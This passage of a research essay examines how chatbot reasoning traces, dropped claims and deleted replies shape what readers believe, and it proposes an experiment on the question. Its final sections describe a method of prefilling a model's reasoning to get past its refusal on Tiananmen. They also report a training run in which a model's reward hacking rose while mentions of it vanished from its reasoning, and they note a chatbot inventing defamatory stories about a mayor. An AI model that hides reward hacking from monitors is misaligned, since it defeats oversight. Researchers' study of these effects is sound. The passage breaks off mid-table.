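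A study of Facebook found a similar pattern over a longer period. Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024), in *Blocking the information war?*, followed 492 public groups that regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy material. Links to RT and Sputnik fell sharply after the ban, and links to other pro-Russian sites barely changed. However, the number of pro-Russian channels among the 50 Telegram channels these groups shared most rose from 7 to 14. The war alone could have caused this increase, since it began only days before the ban and the study had no comparison group outside the EU.

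Santos Okholm and colleagues conclude that a ban creates new interest only among people who hadn't known about the source. This is plausible and fits the finding that bans helped mainly lesser-known authors. But the researchers studied groups that already shared such material, so they couldn't observe people who hadn't known about it.

All of these figures count posts and links. Somebody who stopped sharing RT's articles may have gone on believing every word of them.

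### Censorship in general and censorship of one's own posts

People seem to react differently when censorship affects them personally. Zhu and Fu (2020), in *Speaking up or staying silent?*, found that Chinese internet users tended to keep quiet when censorship was intense in the wider environment, but to voice their opinions when they had experienced it or seen it happen to friends.

Zhang, Tandoc and Han (2022), in *Rage or rationality*, surveyed 481 college students in China. Those who had encountered more censorship were angrier, and they searched for censored topics and posted about them more, though the relationship was modest. Students who were more afraid posted less but didn't read less. The survey can't show which came first, since students who look for sensitive material will run into more censorship.

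These results suggest that users who watch a chatbot delete its reply might look for the missing text, because they have experienced censorship directly. But the experience may be less personal because the deleted words are the chatbot's, not their own. Neither study measured whether people found the censored material more credible.

### Does a dropped claim meet the conditions?

Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when censorship is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they have lost, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evading it. A Streisand effect also requires people to know about the censorship. Jansen and Martin say that backfire usually depends on media coverage. In an interview with Stanford CIS, Margaret Roberts said that visible censorship signals that a government has something to hide, while making information slightly harder to reach can steer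 impatient users away from it.

| Condition | Claim left out of the answer but still in the trace | Reply deleted from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, but nothing disappears | Yes, sometimes while the user is reading |
| Visible | Only to a user who compares the trace with the answer | Yes |
| Affects something people already use | Rarely, since they first saw the claim moments ago | Partly, since they may rely on the chatbot |
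| Easy to get round | There is no barrier to get round | Usually, by asking again or searching elsewhere |

Dropping an ordinary claim is therefore unlikely to backfire. When a model considers 1887 for the Eiffel Tower but answers 1889, nothing blocks readers from finding the first date, which is one click away in the trace, but few people will look.

Deleting an answer is a much better candidate for the Streisand effect, and it could even lead users to other censored information. A DeepSeek user frustrated by deleted answers can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where the company's filter doesn't apply. They might do this to get one answer about Taiwan and end up with a chatbot that also discusses Tiananmen. Most users presumably won't bother, for the same reason that nearly half of the Beijing students never used a free tool.

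### One reader and fifty thousand

A book ban is public, but a chatbot's omission happens in a private conversation and can reach the public only if somebody posts a screenshot. The screenshot can then spread belief in the omitted claim, even though the omission makes each reader less confident in it.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a claim raised belief by 25 points if the answer repeated it and by 10 if the answer left it out. Suppose that 1,000 users see the claim, and that if the model leaves it out, one of them posts a screenshot that reaches another 50,000 people, who react in the same way:

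claim kept: 1,000 × 25 = 25,000 points of belief in total

claim dropped, no screenshot: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

claim dropped, screenshot spreads: 51,000 × 10 = 510,000

The withdrawal effect is −2 points for each reader in the last two cases. The total is much larger in the last case only because more people saw the claim.

A screenshot's audience may also react differently from the original users. Most users don't notice an omission, but a caption such as "look what it deleted" points it out to everyone who sees the post and suggests a motive. People are more likely to post a deleted paragraph about detention camps than a corrected date, so the omissions that circulate will tend to look like cover-ups. People who know chatbots mainly from screenshots will therefore overestimate how often models hide things.

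### The name that ChatGPT couldn't produce

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that the chatbot gave an error message and ended the chat, even when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. NDTV quoted a 30 November post on X saying that people had tried ciphers, riddles and tricks without success. Reddit's conspiracy forum soon had five threads about the name.

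Users wondered which David Mayer was powerful enough to have his name removed. ZME Science reported that one man under suspicion told The Guardian he had never had any contact with ChatGPT. OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and ChatGPT could use the name again within about a day. Mashable SEA's *ChatGPT now responds to searches for David Mayer* (2024) reported that by 3 December, asking ChatGPT about David Mayer brought up a web search result about the curiosity the error had caused.

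The block clearly made more people aware of the name. It was sudden and visible, and getting around it became a game that anyone could join. But ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer rather than deleting a finished one, so there was no omitted claim for people to believe. People came up with their own claims instead, and the theory that a powerful man had arranged the block appears to have been wrong.

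Much suppression also goes unnoticed. The same filter blocked at least six other names, and people seem to have found most of them only because the block on David Mayer's name prompted them to look. Willison (2024) noted that many belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented lurid stories. His name was probably blocked because those stories were false, so anyone who took the block as a sign that ChatGPT knew something damaging about him would have been wrong.

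## Experiments on showing people a model's reasoning

Since late 2025, researchers have run several experiments in which people read a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Most of these experiments tested whether the reasoning made people trust the answer or the model. None appears to have tested whether people believed a claim that appeared only in the reasoning.

### Does visible reasoning raise trust?

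It tends to raise trust modestly, and often without making people more accurate.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and a chatbot to help with them. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. The rest saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers picked problems so that the chatbot got half of them right, which means someone who copied it every time would score 5 out of 10.

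The summaries raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations, but didn't help people solve more problems. The full-trace group also reported more trust, even though it solved fewer problems than the others. Every group overestimated how many problems it had solved, the full-trace group most of all. Its members thought they had solved 7.9 problems on average but had solved 5.5.

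The results for full traces are harder to interpret than the comparison between summaries and bare answers. The summary and bare-answer groups both used GPT-5, but OpenAI does not release GPT-5's raw reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The full-trace group was also the only one with a button to reveal the answer. Its low scores could therefore come from the length of the traces, the different model's writing style, or people never revealing the answer.

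In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. Halfway through, they also began to receive a rating of each candidate's personality, which mattered more than anything else in the file. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. They then overruled the AI more often, as they should have, but they still agreed with it in 81.3% of cases when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points in the group that saw extensive reasoning.

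*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people accept its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Five groups of 25 people judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept more right answers, but not their conclusion that traces do the same for wrong answers.

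| Study and measure | No reasoning | Summary or brief reasoning | Full or extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Fernandes and colleagues: problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| *Revealing AI Reasoning*: agreement with an AI that lacked information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| *Evaluating the False Trust*: right answers accepted | 60.4% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
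| *Evaluating the False Trust*: wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 51.0% | 54.0% |

Each percentage in the last two rows is based on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so even the 14.6-point rise is only just larger than chance would produce. The other two groups read explanations that an AI had written after the answer. A one-sided argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 74.0% and of wrong ones to 58.0%. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. This was the best result for spotting wrong answers, though chance could explain it.

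People who rated a trace as helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who rated it as unhelpful. But participants rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that a convincing trace makes people more likely to accept the answer.

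Reasoning might raise trust because it is easy to read. Fernandes and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, though their results don't fit it perfectly. Readers in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) rated their understanding of DeepSeek R1's reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for raw traces and 4.55 for summaries. If trust depended mainly on ease of reading, summaries should raise it much more than full traces, but Fernandes and colleagues found that the two raised it almost equally. Perhaps people are reassured that the model did a lot of work, whether or not they can follow it.

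In *ReTrace* (2025), a small test of ways to display reasoning traces as diagrams, most participants said that understanding the reasoning made them trust the result, but some had more doubts after seeing the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that highlighting parts of the reasoning can help people recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones persuasive.

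Trust can rise without readers believing any particular claim in the reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, the displayed thinking that raised trust made no factual claim about the user's problem, so there was no such claim for an answer to leave out.

### A trace that contradicts its answer

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, came closest to testing the effect of a claim that appears in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. They had 68 people ask a chatbot six factual questions, and it gave its reasoning with each answer. The researchers had planted an error in the reasoning for three of the questions. For a question about whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the reasoning first placed the city in California and then put it on the Atlantic. The answer correctly placed Miami in Florida.

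People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. Their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5. Both versions gave the same answer, so the claim in the flawed reasoning made the answer somewhat less credible to people even though the answer didn't repeat it.

A sentence about certainty had a slightly bigger effect than a real mistake. Acceptance was 96% when the reasoning ended with a line such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question" and 84% when it ended with a hesitant one. Some people saw the reasoning at once, others after a delay, and others only if they clicked a button. This made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large one.

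Sun and colleagues didn't ask participants whether Miami is in California, and few people would have believed it anyway. They could have measured belief in a dropped claim by using obscure facts and asking participants whether the claim was true. They would still have needed a group that read the false statement without then seeing the answer, since the answer and the rest of the reasoning both contradict it.

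One participant became more wary after finding that the answer "seemed more right, while reasoning said something else". Another said that the reasoning shows whether the answer "is hiding any context". So at least one person reads traces to find out what the answer conceals, even when the questions are about ordinary facts and nobody has mentioned censorship. The experiment can't show how common this is. It also can't show whether the wary participant became more inclined to believe the claim in the trace or doubted everything the chatbot had written.

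### How many readers would notice a dropped claim?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people spot what is missing from an AI's reasoning. Each of their 800 participants looked at a picture and a short description of a situation, then read an AI's reasoning about whether somebody's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some read the reasoning intact. For the others, the researchers had cut an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Everyone then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

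Of those who read intact reasoning, 15.5% reported an error that wasn't there. Some of the people who reported an error in the altered versions were presumably guessing in the same way. If everyone who missed the change still reported an error 15.5% of the time, the share who really noticed is

noticed = (reported − 0.155) ÷ (1 − 0.155)

| Change to the reasoning | Reported an error | Estimated share who noticed |
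|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 28% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% |

The missing steps in Park and colleagues' study were probably harder to notice than dropped claims, because participants had never seen those steps. But participants were asked directly about errors, and ordinary users aren't. Some participants may also have noticed the gap but not counted it as an error because they thought the step was too obvious to state. The 28% figure is a rough guide at best, but it makes it hard to assume that most readers would notice a dropped claim.

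The gap between 28% and 63% also suggests that readers are much less likely to notice a dropped claim when nothing in the answer corrects it. When a trace gives 1887 for the Eiffel Tower and the answer gives 1889, the reader can compare two conflicting dates, as in a contradiction. When the airline's chatbot leaves out its rival's lower fare, nothing in the answer conflicts with the trace, so the reader has to notice that the fare is missing.

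Confident wording made errors harder to spot. People reported an error in 47.0% of cases when the reasoning had a neutral tone and in 40.5% when it was full of phrases like "without doubt". Final answers usually sound more confident than the reasoning does, so people may find it harder to notice what they leave out.

A more recent experiment gives higher figures for planted errors and lower ones for changes of direction. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people from university classes and showed them GPT-5's work on problems in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems. With plain steps, participants found the planted error 95.5% of the time. They did worse in most of the other formats, although slightly more of them preferred the plan format than preferred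 plain steps. However, the traces averaged fewer than four steps. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with the error and some without, so a careful reader could find it by comparing them.

The researchers also asked participants where the reasoning shifted to a different approach, which is often where a model abandons a claim. Participants identified a shift in 60% and 64% of their responses for the two formats that mark shifts most clearly. These figures may be too high, because the researchers counted any step a participant chose, right or wrong. Participants identified a shift in 48% of their responses even for the format that gives a direct answer without working through the problem.

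Real reasoning traces are longer and messier. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the reasoning was too long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. Claims that a model later drops are likely to be in the passages where it does this.

Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment didn't seem bothered by claims that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They rated how well the reasoning matched the final answer, giving full traces an average of 80.6 out of 100 and summaries 76.9. A full trace presumably contains more abandoned ideas than a summary, so if dropped claims bothered readers, the full traces should have scored lower. However, the two groups used different models, which weakens the comparison. Few participants read the reasoning critically. About 21% of the full-trace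 group described working out their own answer and checking it against the model's, while 35% used the chatbot as their main source of answers. Another 10%, including one who asked the chatbot to "dumb it down", found the traces a burden.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested an interface that pointed out omissions to readers and marked unsupported claims. Trust in the model fell by 0.44 standard deviations, but it isn't clear how much of the fall came from pointing out the omissions.

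### Belief in a claim found only in the trace

These experiments establish that visible reasoning tends to make people trust a system and accept its answers somewhat more. Whether they also come to believe the stray claims along the way is a separate matter, and it has practical importance because traces contain false ones even when the answer is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified 24 traces of this kind:

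| Where the error was | Traces |
|---|---|
| An exploratory branch, or a mistake that the model repaired | 8 |
| A supplementary claim | 7 |
| A calculation that didn't affect the answer | 7 |
| The argument for the answer itself | 2 |

None of the errors could be detected from the final answer. The seven supplementary claims are the most worrying for a reader. Errors in exploratory branches often come with some sign that the model has rejected them, but a false remark made in passing may not. A reader who finds the answer correct and concludes that the reasoning was sound would have no reason to doubt the remark.

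Existing experiments also tend to show people tidier reasoning than models produce. In the hiring experiment, the researchers rewrote the AI's reasoning so that every line of argument led to its final recommendation. This removed the abandoned conclusions that a real trace would contain, which might have made the reasoning more persuasive.

No published study appears to have varied whether a claim in a trace survives into the answer while keeping everything else the same.

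### An experiment that would test it

The experiment would include the four conditions described earlier, A to D. Three more groups would see the same materials as C, with a note added.

| Group | What the participants read |
|---|---|
| A | A trace and an answer, neither with the claim |
| B | The claim in the trace and in the answer |
| C | The claim in the trace only |
| D | The claim in the trace, then an unrelated passage as long as the answer |
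| C1 | As C, with a note that the answer leaves the claim out |
| C2 | As C1, and the note adds that the model could not confirm the claim |
| C3 | As C1, and the note adds that the model's instructions rule out the subject |

The claims should be obscure, so that people have little other basis for judging them, and the rest of the answer should neither support nor contradict them. For example, if somebody asks when a small museum is open, the trace could mention that a shipbuilder founded it, while the answer gives only the opening hours. The target claim would be true in half of the exchanges and false in the other half. If omission raised belief in true and false claims equally, readers would be better informed about the true ones and worse informed about the false ones. Every trace should state its claim in the same tone, because Sun and colleagues' results show how much a single sentence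 about certainty can matter.

C − D would measure the withdrawal effect in ordinary use, when many readers overlook the omission. C1 − D would measure the effect of pointing out the omission. Comparing C2 and C3 with C1 would show whether the reason for the omission matters. If people make sensible inferences about a claim's truth from its removal, the note in C2 should lower belief, while the note in C3 should lower it less or even raise it. Reactance also predicts higher belief in C3, so the researchers would have to ask participants about anger to tell the two explanations apart.

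People may ignore the reasons. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested chatbots that sometimes refused to answer, and found that adding explanations to the refusals did not significantly change how confident the AI seemed to users. The researchers would therefore need to check afterwards that participants in C2 and C3 could remember the reason.

A slider from 0 to 100, like the one Costello and colleagues used, would be enough to measure belief itself. Participants should see the slider only after reading, with the target claim mixed in among unrelated statements.

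The check on whether participants noticed the omission should come after all the belief ratings. Participants could mark which claims on a list were in the trace and which were in the answer. Group B should do this too, because the share of B who wrongly remember the claim as missing from the answer shows how often people guess. A more leading question would probably produce more false alarms. When Park and colleagues asked AI models specifically about missing steps in the same kind of error-spotting task, the models found 90% of the missing steps instead of 79%, but their false alarms on intact reasoning rose from 20% to 50%.

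To measure how long any effect lasts, researchers should ask participants to rate half of the claims immediately and the other half a week later, so that nobody rates the same claim twice.

### How many people it needs

The standard formula for comparing the averages of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of passing it if the difference is real.

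The black boxes in Nyhan and colleagues' first redaction experiment raised conspiracy belief by 0.15 standard deviations, which is the best available guess at the size of a withdrawal effect. It gives

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0225 = 697

or about 700 people per group. Seven groups would need 4,900 people, and if a fifth of them failed to come back after a week, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,100. A cheaper version with only C1 and D would need 1,400 for the immediate ratings.

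Existing experiments are much smaller. Fernandes and colleagues had about 187 people per group. If they had also asked about a claim the model left out of its answer, they would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The study of false trust had groups of 25, which can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

Group C is the most difficult, because everyone can see a black box but many readers will overlook a missing sentence. Suppose that 28% notice, as with Park and colleagues' missing steps, and that only they change their minds, by 0.15 standard deviations. The average effect and the number of people needed per group are then

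average effect = 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.042² = 8,889

Few researchers have the resources for that, which is the main reason to include C1. If C1 showed a clear effect, researchers could estimate the effect in ordinary use by combining that result with the share of participants in C who noticed the omission.

The experiment would need fewer people if each person rated several claims. If someone rates k claims, and their ratings of any two have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k times that of a single rating. With four claims and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), this is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4, so 280 people per group would give the same precision as 700 people rating one claim each. But people who have noticed one dropped claim will start looking for others, and by the fourth they may be reading quite differently from ordinary users. The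 researchers could check for this by analysing each person's first rating separately.

A null result would also be useful. With 700 people per group and one rating each, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.1 standard deviations. If slider ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points and C1 and D had the same average, the researchers could rule out a rise in belief of more than about 3 points out of 100.

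## Ways to present or hide dropped claims

Companies that run chatbots can show users the raw reasoning trace, a summary that leaves out dropped claims, or no reasoning at all. They can also keep a dropped claim on the screen, mark it as rejected and say why, or replace text the user has already seen with a notice.

In an invented example, somebody asks a model about the side effects of a hay fever tablet. In its trace, the model recalls a study that linked the tablet to hearing loss, comes back to it twice, and then finds that the journal retracted the study because the researchers could not produce their data. It finds no other evidence for the link. Its answer mentions only drowsiness and a dry mouth.

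| Design | What the user sees about hearing loss |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | The study, two more mentions of it, then the retraction |
| Filtered summary | Nothing, only "Checked the tablet's known side effects" |
| No reasoning | Nothing |
| Marked claim | "Hearing loss: left out, because the journal retracted the only study that reported it" |
| Deletion with a notice | "A study linked this tablet to hearing loss", which vanishes, then "This content is not available" |

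The retraction removes the support for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. Users should therefore end up about as worried about hearing loss as people who never heard of the study.

Readers don't see the claim in either a filtered summary or a bare answer, so none of the proposed mechanisms should change their belief in it. For the other designs, the table shows whether each mechanism should raise or lower belief in the claim.

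| Mechanism | Raw trace | Marked claim | Deletion with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity, secrecy and overhearing | Slightly up, if the trace seems private | No change, since the note addresses the user | Up, since the text is now hard to get |
| Reactance | No change | No change, unless the mark feels like an order | Up |
| Inference from removal | Down, for readers who reach the retraction | Down, for readers who accept the reason | Up or down, depending on why the user thinks it vanished |
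| Repetition | Up, though the retraction offsets some of this | Up slightly, though the note offsets some of this | Up, from the words the user read |
| Continued influence | Some of the rise remains | Less of it remains | Nearly all of it remains |

Deletion is also the likeliest to cause a Streisand effect, because it gives people something to post.

### Showing everything, a summary or nothing

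The raw trace contains everything a reader needs, but the study appears three times before the retraction does. A single mention is enough to produce much of the effect of repetition, and anyone who stops reading early sees the alarming claim but not the retraction. Many will stop early because traces can be very long. *ReTrace* cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions for one small version of R1, and one of its participants admitted to missing things in raw traces "because I just give up on reading it".

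A filtered summary avoids this, but it is hard to produce because many products show the summary while the model is still thinking. Before the model finds the retraction, the summarizer has no basis for leaving the claim out. A live summary might include "Looking into a study on hearing loss" and never mention the retraction. That is worse than the raw trace, where a careful reader could see the retraction. To filter properly, the company would have to hold the summary back until the answer was ready, and users would have nothing to read while they waited.

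If a summary does leave the claim out, readers may mistake it for a full account of the model's work. Summaries also seem to raise trust without making people more accurate.

Showing no reasoning is simple and exposes nobody to the claim. But if the claim came from a retracted study, a user who later finds that study on a forum won't know about the retraction. Users also lose a way to check the answer, and if the hidden reasoning leaks, people might believe it more because it was secret.

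### Deleting what the user has seen

Deleting the claim about the hay fever tablet is probably the worst choice. Users have already read the alarming part and will never see the retraction. They also have to guess why the text disappeared, and some will wonder whether a drug company influenced the answer.

The mock trials with a gap in the tape suggest that users would give the vanished text less weight if they saw an error message than if they saw a content warning. But if no error occurred, the message is a lie, and users who found out would have good reason to doubt the next error message.

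A service can avoid deleting text in front of the user by checking it before displaying it, though this adds some delay. Visible deletion is easier to defend when the aim is to withhold information rather than to change beliefs. If a chatbot starts to write instructions for making a poison, removing them halfway may convince the user that they were accurate, but the user still doesn't have the rest.

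### The case for marking and explaining

When an answer silently drops a claim, readers have to guess the reason, and they often guess wrong. A mark showing that the claim was dropped, and why, gives them the reason. It also attaches doubt to that particular claim, which does much more to counter the effect of repetition than a general warning. When a chatbot openly corrected its own health claims, people trusted it more than when someone else corrected it. A user who has read the note about the tablet will also recognise the study if it turns up again.

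The note should give the reason for dropping the claim. "Rejected" alone suggests that somebody has shown the tablet to be harmless. "The journal retracted the only study that reported this, because the authors could not produce their data" lets readers return to roughly what they believed before they saw the claim. Giving the reason also leaves less room for suspicion, because a retraction is itself a removal, and a reader who hears only that the journal withdrew the study may infer that the study was right.

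This works less well for claims a model drops because of a rule. An honest note from the airline's chatbot would read "We left out a rival's lower fare because we don't discuss competitors", and few airlines would publish that. Companies would probably mark the claims that failed a check and not mention the rest.

If a model marked only the dropped claims that failed a check, its silence about other claims would be more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it drops 100 claims. It drops 80 because they failed a check, and 5 of those are true anyway. It drops the other 20 because of a rule, and 10 of those are true. Marking the 80 would raise the share of true claims among those dropped silently from 15% to 50%.

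no marks: 15 true claims out of 100 silent omissions = 15%

marks on failed checks only: 10 true claims out of 20 silent omissions = 50%

A reader who knew how the marks worked would be right to take unmarked omissions more seriously than before, because most of them would no longer have an innocent explanation.

Giving a reason for the omission may not be enough, either. Redaction boxes raised belief in a conspiracy even when the government explained them. But the government didn't say whether the hidden text was true. A retraction bears directly on whether to believe the claim, so it should have more effect.

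### "Disputed" tags on Trump's posts

Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, tested the effect of labeling claims while leaving them readable. They showed 1,078 American adults four posts in which Donald Trump falsely alleged fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Some participants saw the posts with Twitter's "disputed" tags, others saw them without, and everyone rated how true the claims were.

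The tags had no significant effect on the 290 Trump voters as a whole or on the 673 Biden voters. The 115 people who had voted for somebody else or not at all believed the claims slightly less with the tags, though the difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

The tags seem to have backfired among some Trump voters. Those who knew a lot about politics rated the claims 0.32 standard deviations truer with the tags, and those who were initially sceptical of the fraud story rated them 0.36 standard deviations truer. After correction for multiple tests, only the result for the sceptics was statistically significant (p = 0.024, compared with p = 0.069 for the knowledgeable voters).

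Blanchar and Norris had not predicted a backfire and urge caution about it. They are more confident that the tags failed to help, and they can't tell whether reactance or something else was responsible. The groups at the extremes were small. The knowledgeable group was the top 18.1% and the sceptical group the bottom 14.1%, or about 52 and 41 people if these are shares of the Trump voters.

The experiment is a fairly poor match for the hay fever tablet example. Twitter was contradicting a politician these voters had chosen, whereas a model that marks its own claim is correcting itself, and few people have strong loyalties about antihistamines. A chatbot that marked a claim about election fraud as rejected would be a closer match, and its users might side with the claim if they distrusted the company behind it.

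"Disputed" is also a weak word, because it can suggest that reasonable people disagree. Blanchar and Norris cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which "rated false" lowered belief in fake headlines more than "disputed" did. They also cite work by Pennycook and colleagues, who found that tagging some fake headlines made untagged fake headlines nearby seem slightly more accurate. Traces carry a similar risk, because readers who see three claims marked as rejected may assume that the model has checked all the others.

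Hiding a dropped claim behind a cover may reduce belief in it more than tagging it would. Sharevski and colleagues found that tags on misleading tweets about Covid-19 vaccines did not change belief, but covers that hid the tweets until people clicked did reduce it. An interface could similarly show a line such as "One possible side effect left out: study retracted" and reveal the claim on request, so that readers see the reason first.

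Some people will not notice a mark, whatever kind is used. In the group shown the tags, 47 participants (about 9%, if the two groups were equal in size) later said there hadn't been any.

### Where to put the mark

Only people who open the trace see a note there, but everyone sees a note in the answer, including people who would otherwise never have heard of the claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about the tablet and 5% open the trace. Suppose also that reading about the study raises a reader's belief in the hearing loss by 10 points without a note, or by 2 points with one.

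raw trace, no note: 50 × 10 = 500 points of belief in total

note in the trace: 50 × 2 = 100

note in the answer: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000

The note in the answer does the most harm here, even though it is worded as well as the note in the trace. So it is usually best to mark a dropped claim where it already appears.

The exception is a claim that many users bring with them. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 have already heard about the study but not the retraction, and that the note lowers their belief by 15 points:

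note in the answer: (700 × 2) − (300 × 15) = −3,100

With these numbers, the note in the answer lowers total belief once about 12% of users have already heard of the study. For a famous retracted study, an answer that mentions the retraction is therefore probably better than one that leaves the subject out.

### Two interfaces that reorganise the evidence

Nobody appears to have tested marks on dropped claims in traces, but researchers have built interfaces with some of the same parts.

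*ReTrace* uses a second AI model to divide R1's reasoning into phases, summarize each one and label the steps. Its labels include "Correction", for fixing a mistake, and "Abandonment", for giving up an unproductive line of reasoning. In the experiment, 18 people each studied three traces, one as raw text, one as nested blocks and one as a timeline.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
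| Quality of participants' summaries of the reasoning (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Found where the model became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Confidence in that judgement (median, 1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

People generally found the structured traces easier and described the reasoning better with them, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the diagrams to raw text. They were no better at judging the answers, but the problems were so easy that they had almost no room to improve. So the experiment can't show whether structure helps people decide what to believe.

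The labels can also be wrong. In one trace from the paper, the model works out that a girl saving for a wallet needs another $5, then repeats the sums and gets $5 again. The second AI labelled this "Correction", although the model had corrected nothing. A similar error in a medical chatbot could lead users to think the model had rejected a side effect when it had confirmed it.

PaperTrail, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested at NASA, makes omissions much more prominent. It puts the missing claims on red cards beside the answer, under the heading "Claims omitted from answer", and a coloured bar shows how many claims the answer covered.

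Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale) but relied on it about as much. The similarity between the model's draft and their edited version was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, where 1 means no changes. They also rated PaperTrail as less usable than citations (4.48 against 5.05).

Time pressure probably explains some of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow, and one said the short time made them depend on the AI more. The measure of reliance is also crude, because someone who checked every claim and found the draft acceptable would look the same as someone who checked nothing.

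A red card also doesn't show why a claim was left out. An answer can't include everything in four papers, so many of the missing claims were presumably true but not needed. If readers took the red cards as a sign of a bad answer, they could lose trust in a chatbot that listed every dropped claim, simply because its answers were concise. The list would also have gaps. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their claim-finding software on two existing collections of scientific claims, it recovered 62% of the claims in one and 88% in the other.

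### What outsiders can learn from a trace

All of this assumes the trace is for the person who asked the question. Traces are also useful to people investigating the model, who may be most interested in the dropped claims.

In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 about the Tiananmen Square protests in the ordinary way, and it replied that it wasn't sure how to approach this type of question. They then started its reasoning with the words "I know this" and let it continue. R1 described the students' demands, martial law, a death toll in the thousands and the censorship that followed.

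Another test started R1's reasoning with a sentence about remembering not to discuss sensitive topics, followed by the start of a numbered list. R1 filled in the list with the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, Tibetan independence and several other topics. In Chinese, it listed broad categories of misconduct by the government and the Communist Party.

This is suggestive, but the opening sentence given to R1 stated that such a list existed, and a model can produce a plausible list of taboo subjects without having learned one as a rule. Rager and Bau acknowledge that they don't yet understand how the lists relate to the model's behavior.

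Their method also depends on writing into the model's reasoning, so traces shown in an app would not have been enough. They say that in ordinary use R1 typically avoids forbidden topics in its reasoning as well as in its answers. They could change that reasoning because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, which let them run it themselves. Qiu and colleagues, however, needed only the traces that DeepSeek's developer interface returned to find topics that R1's answers avoided.

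### Training the trace to look clean

A company embarrassed by its model's false leads might try to remove them in training by penalising the model for writing claims it later drops. The trace about the tablet would then list only drowsiness and a dry mouth. But the penalty would act on what the model writes, so the retracted study could still influence the answer without appearing in the trace.

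Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes something similar happening by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) also applied to the model's reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

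If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
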